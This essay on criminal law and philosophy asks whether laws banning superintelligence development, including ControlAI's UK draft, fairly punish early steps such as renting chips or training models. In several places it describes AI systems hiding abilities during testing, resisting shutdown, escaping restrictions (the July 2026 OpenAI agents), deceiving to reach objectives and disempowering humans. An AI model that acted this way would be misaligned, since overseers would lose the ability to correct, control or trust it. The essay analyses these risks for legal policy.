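Some harms happen only because many people each do a little. Von Hirsch calls these accumulative harms. One household throwing its rubbish in the river won't make anyone ill, but a whole town doing so might. Each household contributes directly to the harm, if only slightly, and its neighbours would have thrown their rubbish in anyway.

Much early AI development fits this pattern. The example lab publishes a minor improvement in training, its engineers take what they have learned to other companies, and its demand for chips helps pay for the next factory. If another company eventually builds a superintelligent system, these contributions may have made that happen slightly sooner. It would be unfair to hold the lab responsible for the whole catastrophe on that basis, because its share was tiny and the other company still had to decide to build the system.

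A lab cannot excuse itself by saying that its share made no difference, because every other lab could say the same. It may owe a fair part in a common effort at restraint. As Duff and Marshall note, people will be uncertain what such a duty requires, so the state has reason to spell it out in regulations. But the penalty for a breach should reflect the lab's own contribution, just as we fine people for dumping rubbish rather than convict them of poisoning the town.

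### Conduct of a generally dangerous type

Abstract endangerment offences, such as drunk driving, raise another issue because the harm can occur without anyone else doing anything. A drunk driver's own driving might kill someone, and the harm is remote only in the sense that a particular driver may be perfectly safe. Von Hirsch treats this as a separate ground of imputation, which does not depend on normative involvement.

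Simester and von Hirsch give several reasons why even a safe driver should obey the speed limit, mainly that other drivers count on it. Once everyone expects traffic to move at 55, someone doing 80 makes the road more dangerous however skilled they are. The same argument could apply to labs that hold back only because their rivals do, but it requires a ban that others are already obeying.

The offence must also cover a type of conduct that is usually dangerous. Legislators who set an alcohol limit for drivers can consult accident records. Developers have rented chips and trained models many times without causing the catastrophe the bills address, so the claim that training a superintelligence would usually be dangerous has to rest on reasoning about what such a system would do.

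Courts sometimes fill a gap of this sort with the defendant's purpose. Ten Voorde describes a 2007 Dutch case in which Samir A. kept fertiliser, chemicals, Christmas-tree lights and maps of public buildings in his flat. Recorded telephone calls showed that he wanted to attack several targets, including the Dutch parliament. An appeal court had acquitted him because his preparations were too primitive to threaten anyone, but the Supreme Court held that the objects could count as means to his criminal purpose. Ten Voorde calls this a subjective view of danger, as opposed to an objective one based on how likely the act is to cause harm. The example lab's directors have no such purpose, so their work can only be dangerous in the objective sense, which is much easier to argue for the final training run than for the steps before it.

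### Can Parliament settle the question by definition?

Section 7(2) of ControlAI's draft counts automated AI research, and any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, as facilitating superintelligence. The main offence therefore covers the flaw-finding model. The prosecution would not have to show that the lab's model had brought superintelligence nearer, or that anyone at the lab had thought about superintelligence.

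The draft defines a precursor skill as one in which greater proficiency "is reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to a superintelligent system. But a skill can indicate that superintelligence is near without helping to cause it, just as a high thermometer reading indicates a fever without causing it. The case for responsibility is stronger for automated AI research, because the draft puts it in a category defined by its effects: achieving it must be reasonably expected to make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible.

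ControlAI could answer that a system able to overpower the state would presumably need at least some of these skills, so improving them contributes to building one. This has some force. But improving a skill that superintelligence would need is different from helping to build superintelligence, and the clause sets no threshold to separate the two. Elsewhere the draft calls an improvement material if an expert would see a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity" in that skill, which compares the system only with its own earlier performance. If the courts read section 7(2) in the same way, a lecturer who trained a small, outdated model to break into practice servers, so that students could learn to defend them, might be facilitating superintelligence.

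Parliament can define words as it likes, and a court would have to apply section 7(2) as written, but that does not make the imputation fair. If Parliament enacted that "causing death by driving" includes driving over the alcohol limit, a driver who had killed nobody could be convicted of it, and the conviction would mislead the public about what the driver did. Simester and von Hirsch think people have a moral right not to be falsely censured as criminals, and this seems a clear example of what they mean.

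A statute can create a new duty. Simester and von Hirsch accept that the law sometimes gives people moral reasons they did not have before, for example by solving a coordination problem. Driving on the right is no worse than driving on the left until there is a rule about which side to use. Parliament could likewise forbid developers to improve a model's hacking ability without permission, and a developer who ignored the rule would do wrong. But the wrong would be disobeying that rule, much like the wrong that the draft's lesser offence already punishes with a fine.

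Parliament could also turn the definition into a presumption that the defendant may rebut, like the one Duff and Marshall describe for drivers over the alcohol limit. The lecturer could then show that the practice model had nothing to do with superintelligence. As drafted, section 7(2) makes that evidence irrelevant to guilt.

### A stricter view

Baker (2007), in *The moral limits of criminalizing remote harms*, draws a narrower test from the law of complicity, under which a person is normatively involved in another's crime only if they knowingly assist it, intentionally encourage it or underwrite it. Baker is criticizing the "broken windows" theory of policing, which holds that minor disorder, such as passive begging, signals to criminals that nobody is watching the area. Punishing the beggar for the burglaries that follow would mean punishing someone for the inadvertent effects of what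 they did.

On this view, the lab is not responsible for the customer who attacks the hospital unless it knew what the customer was planning. It presumably knows that some customers will misuse the model, but knowing this is very different from knowingly helping a particular customer do so. The lab is even less responsible for rivals who follow its example.

The British draft takes nearly the opposite approach to individuals. Section 22 treats anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, as having committed it too. It does not explain what makes someone responsible. To escape conviction, an individual would have to show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer at a chip-rental company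 who ought to have guessed what a customer was building, but didn't, could not meet this test. Baker would regard convicting that engineer as punishment for inadvertence.

Baker allows the state to override fairness only when this is necessary to prevent an extraordinarily grave harm. Human extinction is as grave as a harm can be, so supporters of the bills could accept the rest of Baker's argument and argue only that the bills are necessary to prevent it. The fairness constraint also concerns crimes committed by other people, so it offers little protection to a lab whose own system causes the catastrophe.

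### A looser view

Ferzan grants that advocacy, advice and the supply of flamethrowers may be enough to make someone responsible for another person's wrong, but she sees no argument that nothing else is enough. If someone leaves out a potential weapon without good reason, knowing that somebody may use it, it is hard to see why they should be free of blame. She quotes the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who denies that anyone has a moral privilege to stack flax beside a railway where they know the engines throw sparks, or to send a jogger across Central Park at night to fetch cigarettes. The danger comes from sparks in the first case and from people in the second, but it is foreseeable in both.

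Andrew Cornford, whom she also quotes, thinks it would be strange if morality let people impose a risk "as a side-effect of making a profit" merely because the harm requires someone else to act. This describes an AI company's position fairly well. A lab that sold its flaw-finding model to anyone without checking buyers would not have urged or intended an attack on a hospital. Under the narrow account, it would probably escape blame, which seems too generous.

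Ferzan's deeper objection is that Simester and von Hirsch make wrongdoing the main limit on the criminal law without a worked-out theory of what wrongdoing is. They accept that taking an unreasonable risk can be wrong in itself. But deciding which risks are unreasonable requires the same weighing of harm against liberty that imputation was supposed to replace. Ferzan would ask directly whether the risk was justified. She admits that this only replaces one hard question with another, and that she has no full account of which considerations should count or how much.

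Ferzan seems to be right about the final training run. The core-function test is little help with a system that may have no controllable use, and the lab cannot blame anyone else's choice if the system acts alone. The remaining dispute is whether the risk is justified. Her approach has a serious drawback for the earlier steps, because a vast enough harm can make almost any contribution look unjustifiable, including the rental of chips. Imputation at least requires a prosecutor to explain why this person, among the thousands who did something similar, should answer for the result. But Ferzan also thinks it wrong to punish people for a harm they can still simply decide not to cause, and the directors may still be able to switch off the run while it is under way.

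## Is it fair to punish a developer who means no harm and could still stop?

A large training run lasts for weeks or months, and for at least part of that time the people in charge can end it by switching off the machines. Ferzan and Larry Alexander, another American legal philosopher, object to punishing people who can still turn back. By their reasoning, the example lab's directors could rent their chips, write their plans and perhaps even start the final run without deserving a conviction.

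### Punishing a prediction

Ferzan imagines a man, Bob, who wants to kill someone and buys burglar's tools to break into the victim's home. Simester and von Hirsch would object if the state banned such tools altogether because of what their owners might do later. Such a ban would treat adults like children who cannot resist temptation. They seem readier to let the state punish Bob for having the tools and meaning to use them. Ferzan asks why the same objection doesn't apply to punishing Bob. He has not yet put anyone at risk, and whether he ever does is still up to him. If the state convicts him now, it does so because it predicts he will choose badly.

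Alexander and Ferzan (2012), in *Risk and Inchoate Crimes*, argue that someone in Bob's position is not yet culpable, because he may change his mind and any intention about the future is conditional. The example lab's directors presumably mean to finish the final run unless the money runs out or a test shows something alarming. Convicting them on the first day treats them as if they had already seen the alarming test and carried on. Circumstances may also change in ways that affect how blameworthy the later act would be. For instance, somebody might find a reliable way to control the system before the run ends.

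Alexander and Ferzan also raise the problem of people who waver. If a director decides to go ahead, loses her nerve and then changes her mind again, it is hard to say whether she has done wrong once or twice, or whether she is any worse than a colleague who made up his mind that morning. Nobody needs to answer these questions about someone who has released a danger.

Andrew Ashworth, an English criminal law scholar whom Ferzan quotes, is less radical. He would allow a conviction for an attempt, but only if the person came close to the crime and showed a high level of culpability and commitment. If any act done with a bad intention were enough, he argues, people would have to give up valuable options that may well be harmless. The law would condemn them while the harm still depended on other events, and would deny them the chance to back out, out of remorse or cowardice. It would also give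 the police considerable power over individuals. That last worry is serious for AI companies, because hiring engineers and leasing a data centre look much the same whether the run they lead to is forbidden or permitted. Investigators who suspected bad plans could therefore find grounds to search nearly any lab they liked.

Heavy penalties for early steps can also backfire. In *Is Prevention Better than Cure*, a critique of Spanish law that also discusses Britain's, Alonso Rimo (2021) warns that if preparation carries the same sentence as the finished crime, someone who has begun preparing has an extra reason to go through with it. ControlAI's draft sets the same maximum penalty for automated AI research, developing superintelligence and deploying it.

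A developer who stopped early would still benefit under the draft, because each further day of work would count as a further offence and a judge would have to consider any steps the offender took to limit the risk. Ministers would also have to set up a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution did not deter people from reporting accidents. But the draft contains no defence for a director who deliberately starts a run and then chooses to stop it three weeks later. The Model Penal Code gives a defence to people who voluntarily abandon an attempt. Adding a similar defence to the draft would partly answer Ashworth's objection, and it would suit a bill whose main purpose is to get people to stop.

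A serious drawback of Alexander and Ferzan's own position is that it would apparently rule out convicting Campbell of attempted robbery even if he had got through the post office door, as long as he could still have turned round and left. *Inchoate criminality*, a chapter that covers attempts, endangerment, possession and preparation, concludes that lawmakers should be cautious about such offences but that there is no case for "blanket scepticism". Most people would probably agree, and they could still think, with Ashworth, that renting chips is much too early a point for criminal liability.

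### Stopping the run without convicting anyone

Ferzan would let the state stop Bob without punishing him, on grounds borrowed from self-defence that she sets out in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence* (2014). Suppose a man points a gun at you and says he is going to kill you. You may shoot first, and he cannot complain that he might have missed or changed his mind, because by threatening you he gave up any claim that you should wait and see. You can justify stopping him by showing only that he is in no position to object, but the state could not punish him without showing that he already deserved it.

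Ferzan thinks that, for the same reason, the state can act on a prediction if the person intends harm or is willing to risk it unjustifiably, and has done something to carry out the plan. A fact-finder would decide whether these conditions held. An agency would then supervise the person closely enough to prevent that particular crime, review the case at set times, and stop once the person gave up the plan. She had argued in *Inchoate Crimes at the Prevention/Punishment Divide* (2011) that prevention can take account of a change of heart in a way that criminal law cannot. In *Danger*, Alexander and Ferzan likewise prefer openly preventive restrictions to stretching the criminal law to cover people who have not yet done anything culpable.

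Stopping a training run is much less drastic than shooting an aggressor or confining Bob. Officials can have the machines switched off without detaining anyone, which is roughly what the suspension notices and emergency directions in ControlAI's draft are for.

The state might be entitled to interrupt the run even if the directors honestly and reasonably believed it was safe. Ferzan discusses a man who has been pushed down a well and will crush the person at the bottom. The falling man has done nothing wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether the person below may kill him to survive. Interrupting an innocent company's work is far easier to justify, because the company loses only time and money.

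Ashworth distrusts civil orders against dangerous people because a government can use them to avoid the presumption of innocence. Because of this concern, Ferzan tentatively suggests that the state should have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. That standard seems too demanding for an order that only halts a computation, since she had in mind orders that might confine a person at home or control whom they met.

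Companies that ignored an order to stop would still have to face some threat of punishment. But a company that defies a lawful order has already done something wrong, so punishing it would not depend on a prediction. If a power to halt dangerous runs worked well, the case for convicting people at the earlier steps would be much weaker. The power would work badly if officials learned of the run too late.

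### When would it be too late to switch off?

Bob controls what happens until he attacks, but a developer may lose control without noticing. Pinsent Masons reported that Sobel described superintelligence as able to replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down. If the final run produced such a system and it hid its abilities during testing, the directors might go on believing for weeks that they could end the run at any time.

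There is some evidence that models can act in ways their developers did not intend. The OpenAI agents whose behaviour came to light in July 2026 got onto the internet on their own. Pinsent Masons also mentioned that AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed increasingly sophisticated unprompted actions, including a case in which an AI tool used deception to reach its objective. These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, but they show that a company cannot assume a model is harmless just because the company has not decided to release it.

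Suppose the directors think that on each day of a hundred-day run there is one chance in a thousand that the system will slip out of their control unnoticed. Over the whole run, that is nearly one chance in ten. A director who stops the run after fifty days has already exposed everyone to a chance of about one in twenty, and stopping does not undo that exposure. A charge covering those fifty days would concern a risk she had already imposed, so it would not depend on predicting what she would have done on day 51.

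The figures are invented, and the true chance might be tiny. How likely a catastrophe is and how much evidence the state needs before it acts are separate questions. But if there is a real chance that the danger is already out of the director's control, Alexander and Ferzan's objection no longer counts against punishing the director.

The objection still holds when the lab rents compute, because chips do nothing until someone uses them and the directors can decide not to. It mostly holds when the lab trains the flaw-finding model too, because the main danger begins with a later decision to let customers use the model. A lab that trained the model with open internet access and nobody watching would have a weaker case.

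Whether AI research counts as automated depends on who makes the decisions. The staff approvals that allow a lab to comply with ControlAI's draft also give somebody a chance to change their mind. A lab that keeps these approvals still has the kind of control that Alexander and Ferzan care about, while a lab that gives them up has begun to lose it, even if a technician can still shut the system down. This is a reasonably good answer to the complaint that the draft would treat two labs differently for running identical experiments.

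During the final training run, the objection stops applying at some point that nobody can identify in advance. A model at the start of training has learned almost nothing and cannot escape, but a month later the directors may be unable to rule out an escape. A legislature that wanted a clear rule could apply the offence from the start of the run, which would be somewhat too early but easy to follow. Both bills apply even earlier. The British offence covers any activity designed to develop superintelligence, which would include drawing up plans for a run that never took place. At that stage nothing could have escaped, and a conviction would indeed rest on what the directors might do next.

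### Where is the fault if nobody means harm?

Even when the directors have already taken a risk, the prosecution has to show that they were at fault. In preparatory offences, the fault usually lies in the offender's purpose. That is why section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 can carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for an act as slight as buying a rucksack. According to the official notes on the Act, Parliament wanted to cover people who had not done enough to be guilty of an attempt and who intended to carry out terrorism but had no specific offence in mind.

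The terrorist intention makes this offence defensible. Parliament has sometimes gone further. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Criminalising Pre-Inchoate Terrorism-Related Offences*, Lee notes that a person can now commit a crime by viewing, even once, material likely to be useful to a terrorist. Lee finds that offences this early are hard to fit within a framework of responsibility for wrongful conduct.

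Most AI developers have no purpose like a terrorist's. The intentional form of ControlAI's main offence requires only an intention to do the work, and the directors of the example lab would say they were doing it to cure diseases. A supporter of the bill could answer that some projects are wrong whatever the builder hopes for. A physicist who built a nuclear bomb out of curiosity, and never meant to use it, would still deserve a long sentence. The maximum sentence in the US proposal is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

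That seems right about the physicist, but the physicist is at fault for exposing the neighbours to an enormous risk for no good reason. The comparison therefore depends on how dangerous the AI project is. The directors' good intentions are a poor excuse if the final run is as dangerous as a bomb in a garage, but the flaw-finding model is nowhere near that dangerous. For developers who mean well, the fault has to lie in taking an unreasonable risk, and the law then has to decide whether they are guilty only if they knew they were taking it.

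### A developer who never thought about the risk

In the leading English case on that question, described in e-lawresources' *R v G & R*, two boys aged 11 and 12 lit some old newspapers outside a Co-op shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and did more than £1 million of damage. Under the law at the time, people were reckless if they created an obvious risk and gave no thought to it, even if they were children who might not have seen what was obvious to an adult.

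In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords quashed the boys' convictions and changed the law. A person is now reckless about causing damage only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk. According to a summary in Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the reasoning was that someone who genuinely fails to see a risk may be guilty of "stupidity or lack of imagination", but neither should expose a person to conviction for a serious crime.

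Section 8 of ControlAI's draft sets a different test for recklessness. The prosecution would have to show a substantial risk that the work could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. It would also have to show that the developer either proceeded despite that risk or "failed to give due consideration" to it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. A developer who never thought about superintelligence could therefore be convicted of recklessness, which *R v G* would not allow.

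The draft avoids one fault of the old law, a test that made no allowance for a defendant's youth or lack of mental capacity. The High Court of Australia noted that the Lords rejected that test in *R v G*. Section 8 compares developers with people who know as much as they do, so a student would not have to show the foresight of a leading laboratory. The court would also have to consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the developer had ignored warnings or test results.

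There is a case for punishing thoughtlessness here. The boys were children playing with newspapers, whereas a company that trains the most advanced models has specialists, money and months in which to think. A director who never asks what the model might do has failed at an important part of the job. If guilt required awareness, some directors might also avoid finding out about the risks. English law already punishes some people severely for dangers they did not notice. A doctor whose gross negligence kills a patient can be guilty of manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. But that offence requires a death, and the risk of death must have been serious and obvious. ControlAI's offence requires no death, and the risk that the developer overlooked need only be a risk of helping to bring about superintelligence, which falls short of a risk of killing anyone.

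Section 8(2) makes this worse by presuming a substantial risk from a material improvement in a precursor skill. The next subsection, on failure to take prescribed precautions, allows the defendant to respond with "evidence to the contrary". Section 8(2) does not include those words, so a prosecutor could argue that Parliament meant its presumption to be final.

Suppose the example lab's model unexpectedly becomes better at breaking into servers. On the prosecutor's reading, the lab could not defend itself by proving that superintelligence was no nearer. It could still argue that it had considered the risk properly, or that a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. But a jury that must assume the risk was substantial will probably be less willing to believe that a reasonable developer would have taken it.

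### Who has to prove what?

Since *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), English courts have generally required the prosecution to prove guilt, including the guilty state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt. Ferzan links this rule to the view that a false conviction is an egregious wrong, and to the state's far greater resources.

Section 22 of the draft departs from this rule. The prosecution would not have to prove that someone who contributed to another person's offence had any particular state of mind. Instead, the accused would have to "show" all three parts of the defence, which concern intention, knowledge and reasonable precautions.

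Suppose an engineer at the example lab tidied up code samples for the flaw-finding model. If the lab committed an offence, she contributed to it. Suppose also that, after hearing all the evidence, the jury thinks it exactly as likely as not that she could reasonably have known. If the prosecution had to prove that she could have known, the jury would acquit her. Under section 22, it would have to convict her if the courts read "show" in the usual way, as meaning to prove something more likely than not. Even if she proved that she could not have known, she would be convicted if she had skipped some reasonable check, which is odd because she had no reason to suspect what the check was meant to guard against.

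The European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence but does not forbid every rule of this kind. In *Salabiaku v France*, the European Court of Human Rights held that states must keep presumptions of guilt "within reasonable limits" that take into account what is at stake for the accused. Ferzan recounts that the British courts then developed a balancing test in *Sheldrake* that lets Parliament shift the burden of proof if doing so is proportionate to a legitimate aim.

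In that case, decided in 2004, the House of Lords accepted that a drunk man in charge of a car could be required to prove that he was unlikely to drive it. The Lords also considered a defence to the crime of belonging to a banned terrorist organisation. They decided that a defendant needed only to produce some evidence for that defence, and the prosecution then had to disprove it. The motoring offence carried a few months in prison, and the terrorism offence up to ten years. With life imprisonment at stake, a court might well read section 22(2) in the same way as the terrorism defence. ControlAI could remove the doubt by writing that rule into the section, which would give the engineer a fair chance of acquittal.

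### When developers say that the risk is real

Awareness may be easy to prove against senior people. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders unveiled his bill. A chief executive who has warned the public about superintelligence, or whose company has promised to pause if its safeguards fall behind, can hardly tell a jury that he was unaware of the danger. *The unresolved problem of recklessness*, written while the old test was still law, points out that a jury may, and generally should, find that a defendant knew of a risk everyone would have known. That inference is stronger when the defendant has publicly warned of the risk.

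A company's warnings about superintelligence do not prove the same thing about everyone who works there. The engineer who tidied the code may never have read her employer's policy papers. Someone can also warn about superintelligence in general without believing that this particular run might produce it. The chief executive might say he was worried about systems several generations away, or about his competitors.

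Knowing about a risk is not enough to make someone reckless either. Surgeons know that operations can kill, and we don't call them reckless when the operation is worth the risk. The directors could similarly argue that the chance of curing diseases justifies the risk they are taking. Their argument would be weaker than the surgeon's, because surgeons explain the risk to their patients and ask permission, and the directors have not asked the people they may be endangering. They could add that a less careful company would build the same system if they stopped. If that is true, it matters to whether the risk was reasonable, but the argument would be much weaker if a ban also bound the other company.

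A law that relied heavily on public warnings might discourage companies from giving them. Section 8 partly avoids this, because a company could be guilty even if it gave no warning and never considered the danger. It also deals with another awkward result of *R v G*. Suppose two directors start identical runs. One believes there is a one in ten chance that the run will kill everybody, and the other, after reading the same research, sincerely puts the chance at one in a billion. If the court judges each by the danger they believed they were creating, the first will almost certainly fail to justify the run and the second may be acquitted. Under section 8, the court would ask what a reasonable person with the second director's knowledge would have done. His sincere belief would not protect him if the research plainly did not support so much confidence.

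## Does the threat of catastrophic, irreversible harm justify acting earlier?

The objections about imputation and culpability concern what a developer deserves, whereas supporters of early intervention ask what the state could still do if it waited. Their argument depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, whether anyone could repair the damage, and whether the law could respond afterwards. It does not require the example lab's directors to be wicked, or even careless.

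### Why waiting may not work

A head teacher who receives an anonymous bomb threat will usually empty the school, although most such threats are hoaxes, but would probably ignore an equally doubtful warning about a stink bomb. The more serious the harm, the lower the probability at which it makes sense to act. The philosopher Tom Sorell applies this idea to crime in *The Scope of Serious Crime and Preventive Justice* (2016), arguing that the more serious a crime is, the easier it is to justify preventing it, even by means that would normally be wrong, such as undercover deception.

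Most safety law also develops by trial and error. After a ferry sinks or a factory burns down, investigators work out why, legislators change the rules, and other people benefit. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, and people who had permanently lost control of their society might be unable to act on what they had learned. A legislature that waited for proof that superintelligence was dangerous might therefore get that proof too late to act on it.

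No one could punish the people responsible for human extinction, because there would be no police, court or defendant left. A director deciding whether to start the final training run therefore has no reason to fear being punished for causing it. To deter the director, criminal law has to threaten punishment for something that happens earlier. Suing for compensation would not work either. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* discusses how poorly private lawsuits deal with risks of irreparable injury, and contrasts them with the safety standards that American regulators set in advance for workplaces and the environment.

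This last point is weaker for smaller disasters. If an AI system caused an epidemic that killed a million people, courts would still exist, and the prospect of a trial might deter developers now. The argument also shows only that the law must apply before the catastrophe. Renting chips, training the flaw-finding model and starting the final run all come before it, so a supporter of the bills needs a further reason to choose one over another.

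### Punishing preparation for mass killing

Sorell defends making it a crime to prepare for the worst offences, such as a terrorist attack meant to kill a great many people. He is replying to Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, who argue that a punishment must fit what the offender did, whereas a preventive measure aims only to reduce future harm and need not treat people as responsible agents.

Sorell answers that wanting to prevent theft does not commit a shop to shooting shoplifters at the door, even if that could prevent more theft. Preventive measures can also be proportionate. Sorell sees no disrespect in using the threat of punishment to give someone who has set off towards an atrocity a reason to reconsider. The punishment should be much lighter than for the atrocity itself, because the preparations may have done very little harm.

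The example lab's directors do not intend an atrocity, so this defence does not apply to them directly. Sorell's account of what makes a crime serious is more useful to supporters of the bills. He counts as serious not only crimes that hurt particular victims but also crimes that undermine the institutions protecting a basic standard of living. He ranks bribing judges or the police near the top because it makes every other crime easier. A system able to overpower the army and the police, as the British definition requires, would threaten all these institutions at once. Building one could therefore be very serious even if nobody died.

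But Sorell also warns against long lists of serious crimes. Schedule 1 to the UK's Serious Crime Act 2007 lists copyright infringement and fishing by prohibited methods alongside arms trafficking and child prostitution. Courts can restrict where people convicted of these offences work, travel and do business for up to five years after they leave prison. This may make sense for a gangster whose old associates want him back, but it could be unjust to someone who has only copied films. Sorell has similar doubts about preparatory terrorism offences vague enough to apply to academic researchers.

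ControlAI's draft has the same weakness. It treats acquiring money as a precursor skill, so a firm that improved a model's ability to trade shares could face the same charge as a lab trying to build a system that could overthrow the state. Sorell's reasoning supports the charge against the lab much more than the charge against the firm. It also counts against setting the same maximum sentence for early and late steps.

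### A crime of endangering humanity

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes a new international crime called postericide. A person would commit it by intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". By near extinction, she means that an extinction mechanism is under way, which is a process that would wipe out the species if it continued.

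Postericide would be an abstract endangerment offence, like drink-driving. It would forbid conduct of a kind that creates or worsens an extinction mechanism. McKinnon bases the crime on the damage that near extinction would do to the security of the people living through it. A court would therefore not have to decide whether human extinction would be bad in itself, and philosophers find it hard to explain why it would be.

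Her proposal is narrower than the British draft in important ways. She counts people as reckless only if they know they are imposing a danger they have no right to impose, so a developer who never thought about the danger would not be guilty. She also expects that only large organisations, such as states and multinational companies, could act on the necessary scale. The defendants would be individuals suitably connected with what those organisations did. In one of her imaginary cases, an American president withdraws from the Paris climate agreement. In another, a fossil-fuel company cools the planet with reflective particles and then collapses, after which temperatures rise sharply. She does not think ordinary people do wrong by going about their daily lives, even though their emissions add to the danger.

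Probably none of the example lab's four steps would be postericide. McKinnon groups AI with dangers that are supported by much less evidence or reliable theory than climate change or nuclear war, and she does not argue that any real person has committed the crime. To convict the directors over the final run, a prosecutor would have to show that it was the kind of conduct that creates an extinction mechanism. Renting chips certainly is not, and causing a loss of human control might not be either if people went on living and having children.

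McKinnon also worries that people might respond to such a law by hiding their work, which could make the danger worse. If ten labs each create a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 1 in 100. A ban that closed nine of them would increase the total risk if the tenth continued in secret, stopped consulting outside experts and became more than ten times as dangerous.

The largest training runs would be hard to hide because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues rely on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Theoretical research needs less equipment and is easier to conceal. McKinnon's warning therefore applies more strongly to an offence that covers research than to one limited to the largest runs.

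### Eight billion lives and a very small probability

Suppose a law against the final run would lower the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by 1 in 10,000. It would avert 800,000 expected deaths, more than the number of people who die in Britain each year. Few criminal laws save so many lives. A legislature that rejected this one because 1 in 10,000 sounded too small to matter would be making a terrible mistake. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) thinks people sometimes make this mistake, and he gives it as one reason for special precautions against the worst outcomes.

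If extending the law to the rental of chips lowered the chance by a further 1 in a billion, it would still avert eight expected deaths, which would normally be a respectable reason for a law. But nobody could know that the extension had this effect. It might just as easily raise the chance by the same amount, for instance by sending customers to a less careful supplier abroad. Someone could make the same claim for a ban on university courses in machine learning, or on textbooks about the mathematics behind it. With eight billion lives at stake, guesses that no one can check could be used to justify criminalising almost any work with computers.

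Counting future generations makes this problem worse. If extinction would also prevent a million billion future lives, lowering its probability by 1 in a billion would save a million lives in expectation. Even the textbooks could then seem dangerous if they raised the risk by that much.

Legislators can avoid crediting one part of a law with another part's benefits by testing each part separately. The ban on the final run and the extension to chip rental would together avert 800,008 expected deaths, but the extension accounts for only eight of them. Preventing eight expected deaths would have to justify imprisoning people for renting chips, along with the investigations and lost business that would follow.

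Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny probabilities of vast stakes determine what we do. An obvious way to avoid this is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies to several technical arguments against such attempts, including Beckstead and Thomas's argument that discarding small probabilities is bound to fail.

A cut-off is difficult to apply in practice. If 100,000 people each add 1 in a billion to the risk, together they add about 1 in 10,000, but a court that applied a cut-off of 1 in a million to each person would ignore all of it. The cut-off therefore has to apply to a type of conduct, and somebody has to decide how broad that type is. Neither bill sets a minimum probability.

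### Does Shue's threshold keep tiny probabilities out?

The philosopher Henry Shue tried to avoid this sort of arithmetic when he wrote about climate change. In *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* (2010), he argued that we should ignore questions of probability, beyond a minimal level, when three conditions hold:

1. **Massive loss.** The possible losses are enormous.
2. **Threshold likelihood.** The losses are significantly likely, even if nobody can give a precise figure, because we understand well how they would happen and the conditions for them are building up.
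3. **Non-excessive cost.** Prevention does not cost too much, considering both the size of the possible losses and other important demands on our resources.

Human extinction clearly meets the first condition. Whether the third is met depends on the measure. A register of large chip customers would cost little, while halting a whole industry would cost a great deal. But because Shue judges the cost partly by the size of the loss, someone who fears extinction could call almost any cost reasonable. The second condition must therefore do most to exclude far-fetched dangers.

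The conditions for an AI catastrophe seem to be building up. Companies are training more capable models, and some openly aim to build models that surpass people at everything. It is much less clear that anyone understands well how these conditions would lead to a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues describe the mechanism roughly as follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, so developers do not choose a model's aims directly and cannot reliably read them afterwards. A model may come to pursue aims its developers never wanted. If it became capable enough, it might disempower people to stop them from interfering, or destroy them as a side effect of pursuing something else.

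Good evidence supports the early part of this account. Developers have repeatedly found models cheating on tasks and misleading users, and in the July 2026 incident OpenAI's agents broke out of the restrictions on a safety exercise. The later part, in which a system becomes able to defeat every human attempt to stop it and keeps its unwanted aims, rests mostly on reasoning about systems that do not exist. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air and have understood for more than a century how it traps heat. AI researchers have nothing comparable, so on a strict reading the threat of superintelligence does not meet Shue's second condition.

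Supporters of a ban might reply that not understanding a powerful machine is a reason to fear it more. They are partly right, but a rule that treated ignorance as evidence of danger would justify acting on every frightening story. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists answered convincingly that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying anything. Nobody can give a similar answer about superintelligence, because nothing like it has ever existed. The fear of superintelligence is therefore harder to dismiss, though less evidence supports it than supports the fear of a hotter climate.

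Shue also presents his conditions as sufficient for prompt action, but does not claim that they are necessary. The state may still be justified in acting when they are not met, but supporters of the bills must then argue that the danger is likely enough to justify each offence. For the chips and the flaw-finding model, they would need to explain how these steps lead to extinction, which nobody has yet done in much detail.

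### How likely is a catastrophe?

There is no scientific way to work out the odds of an AI catastrophe, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, and published guesses go up to at least 99%. The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Among the 1,321 who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures.

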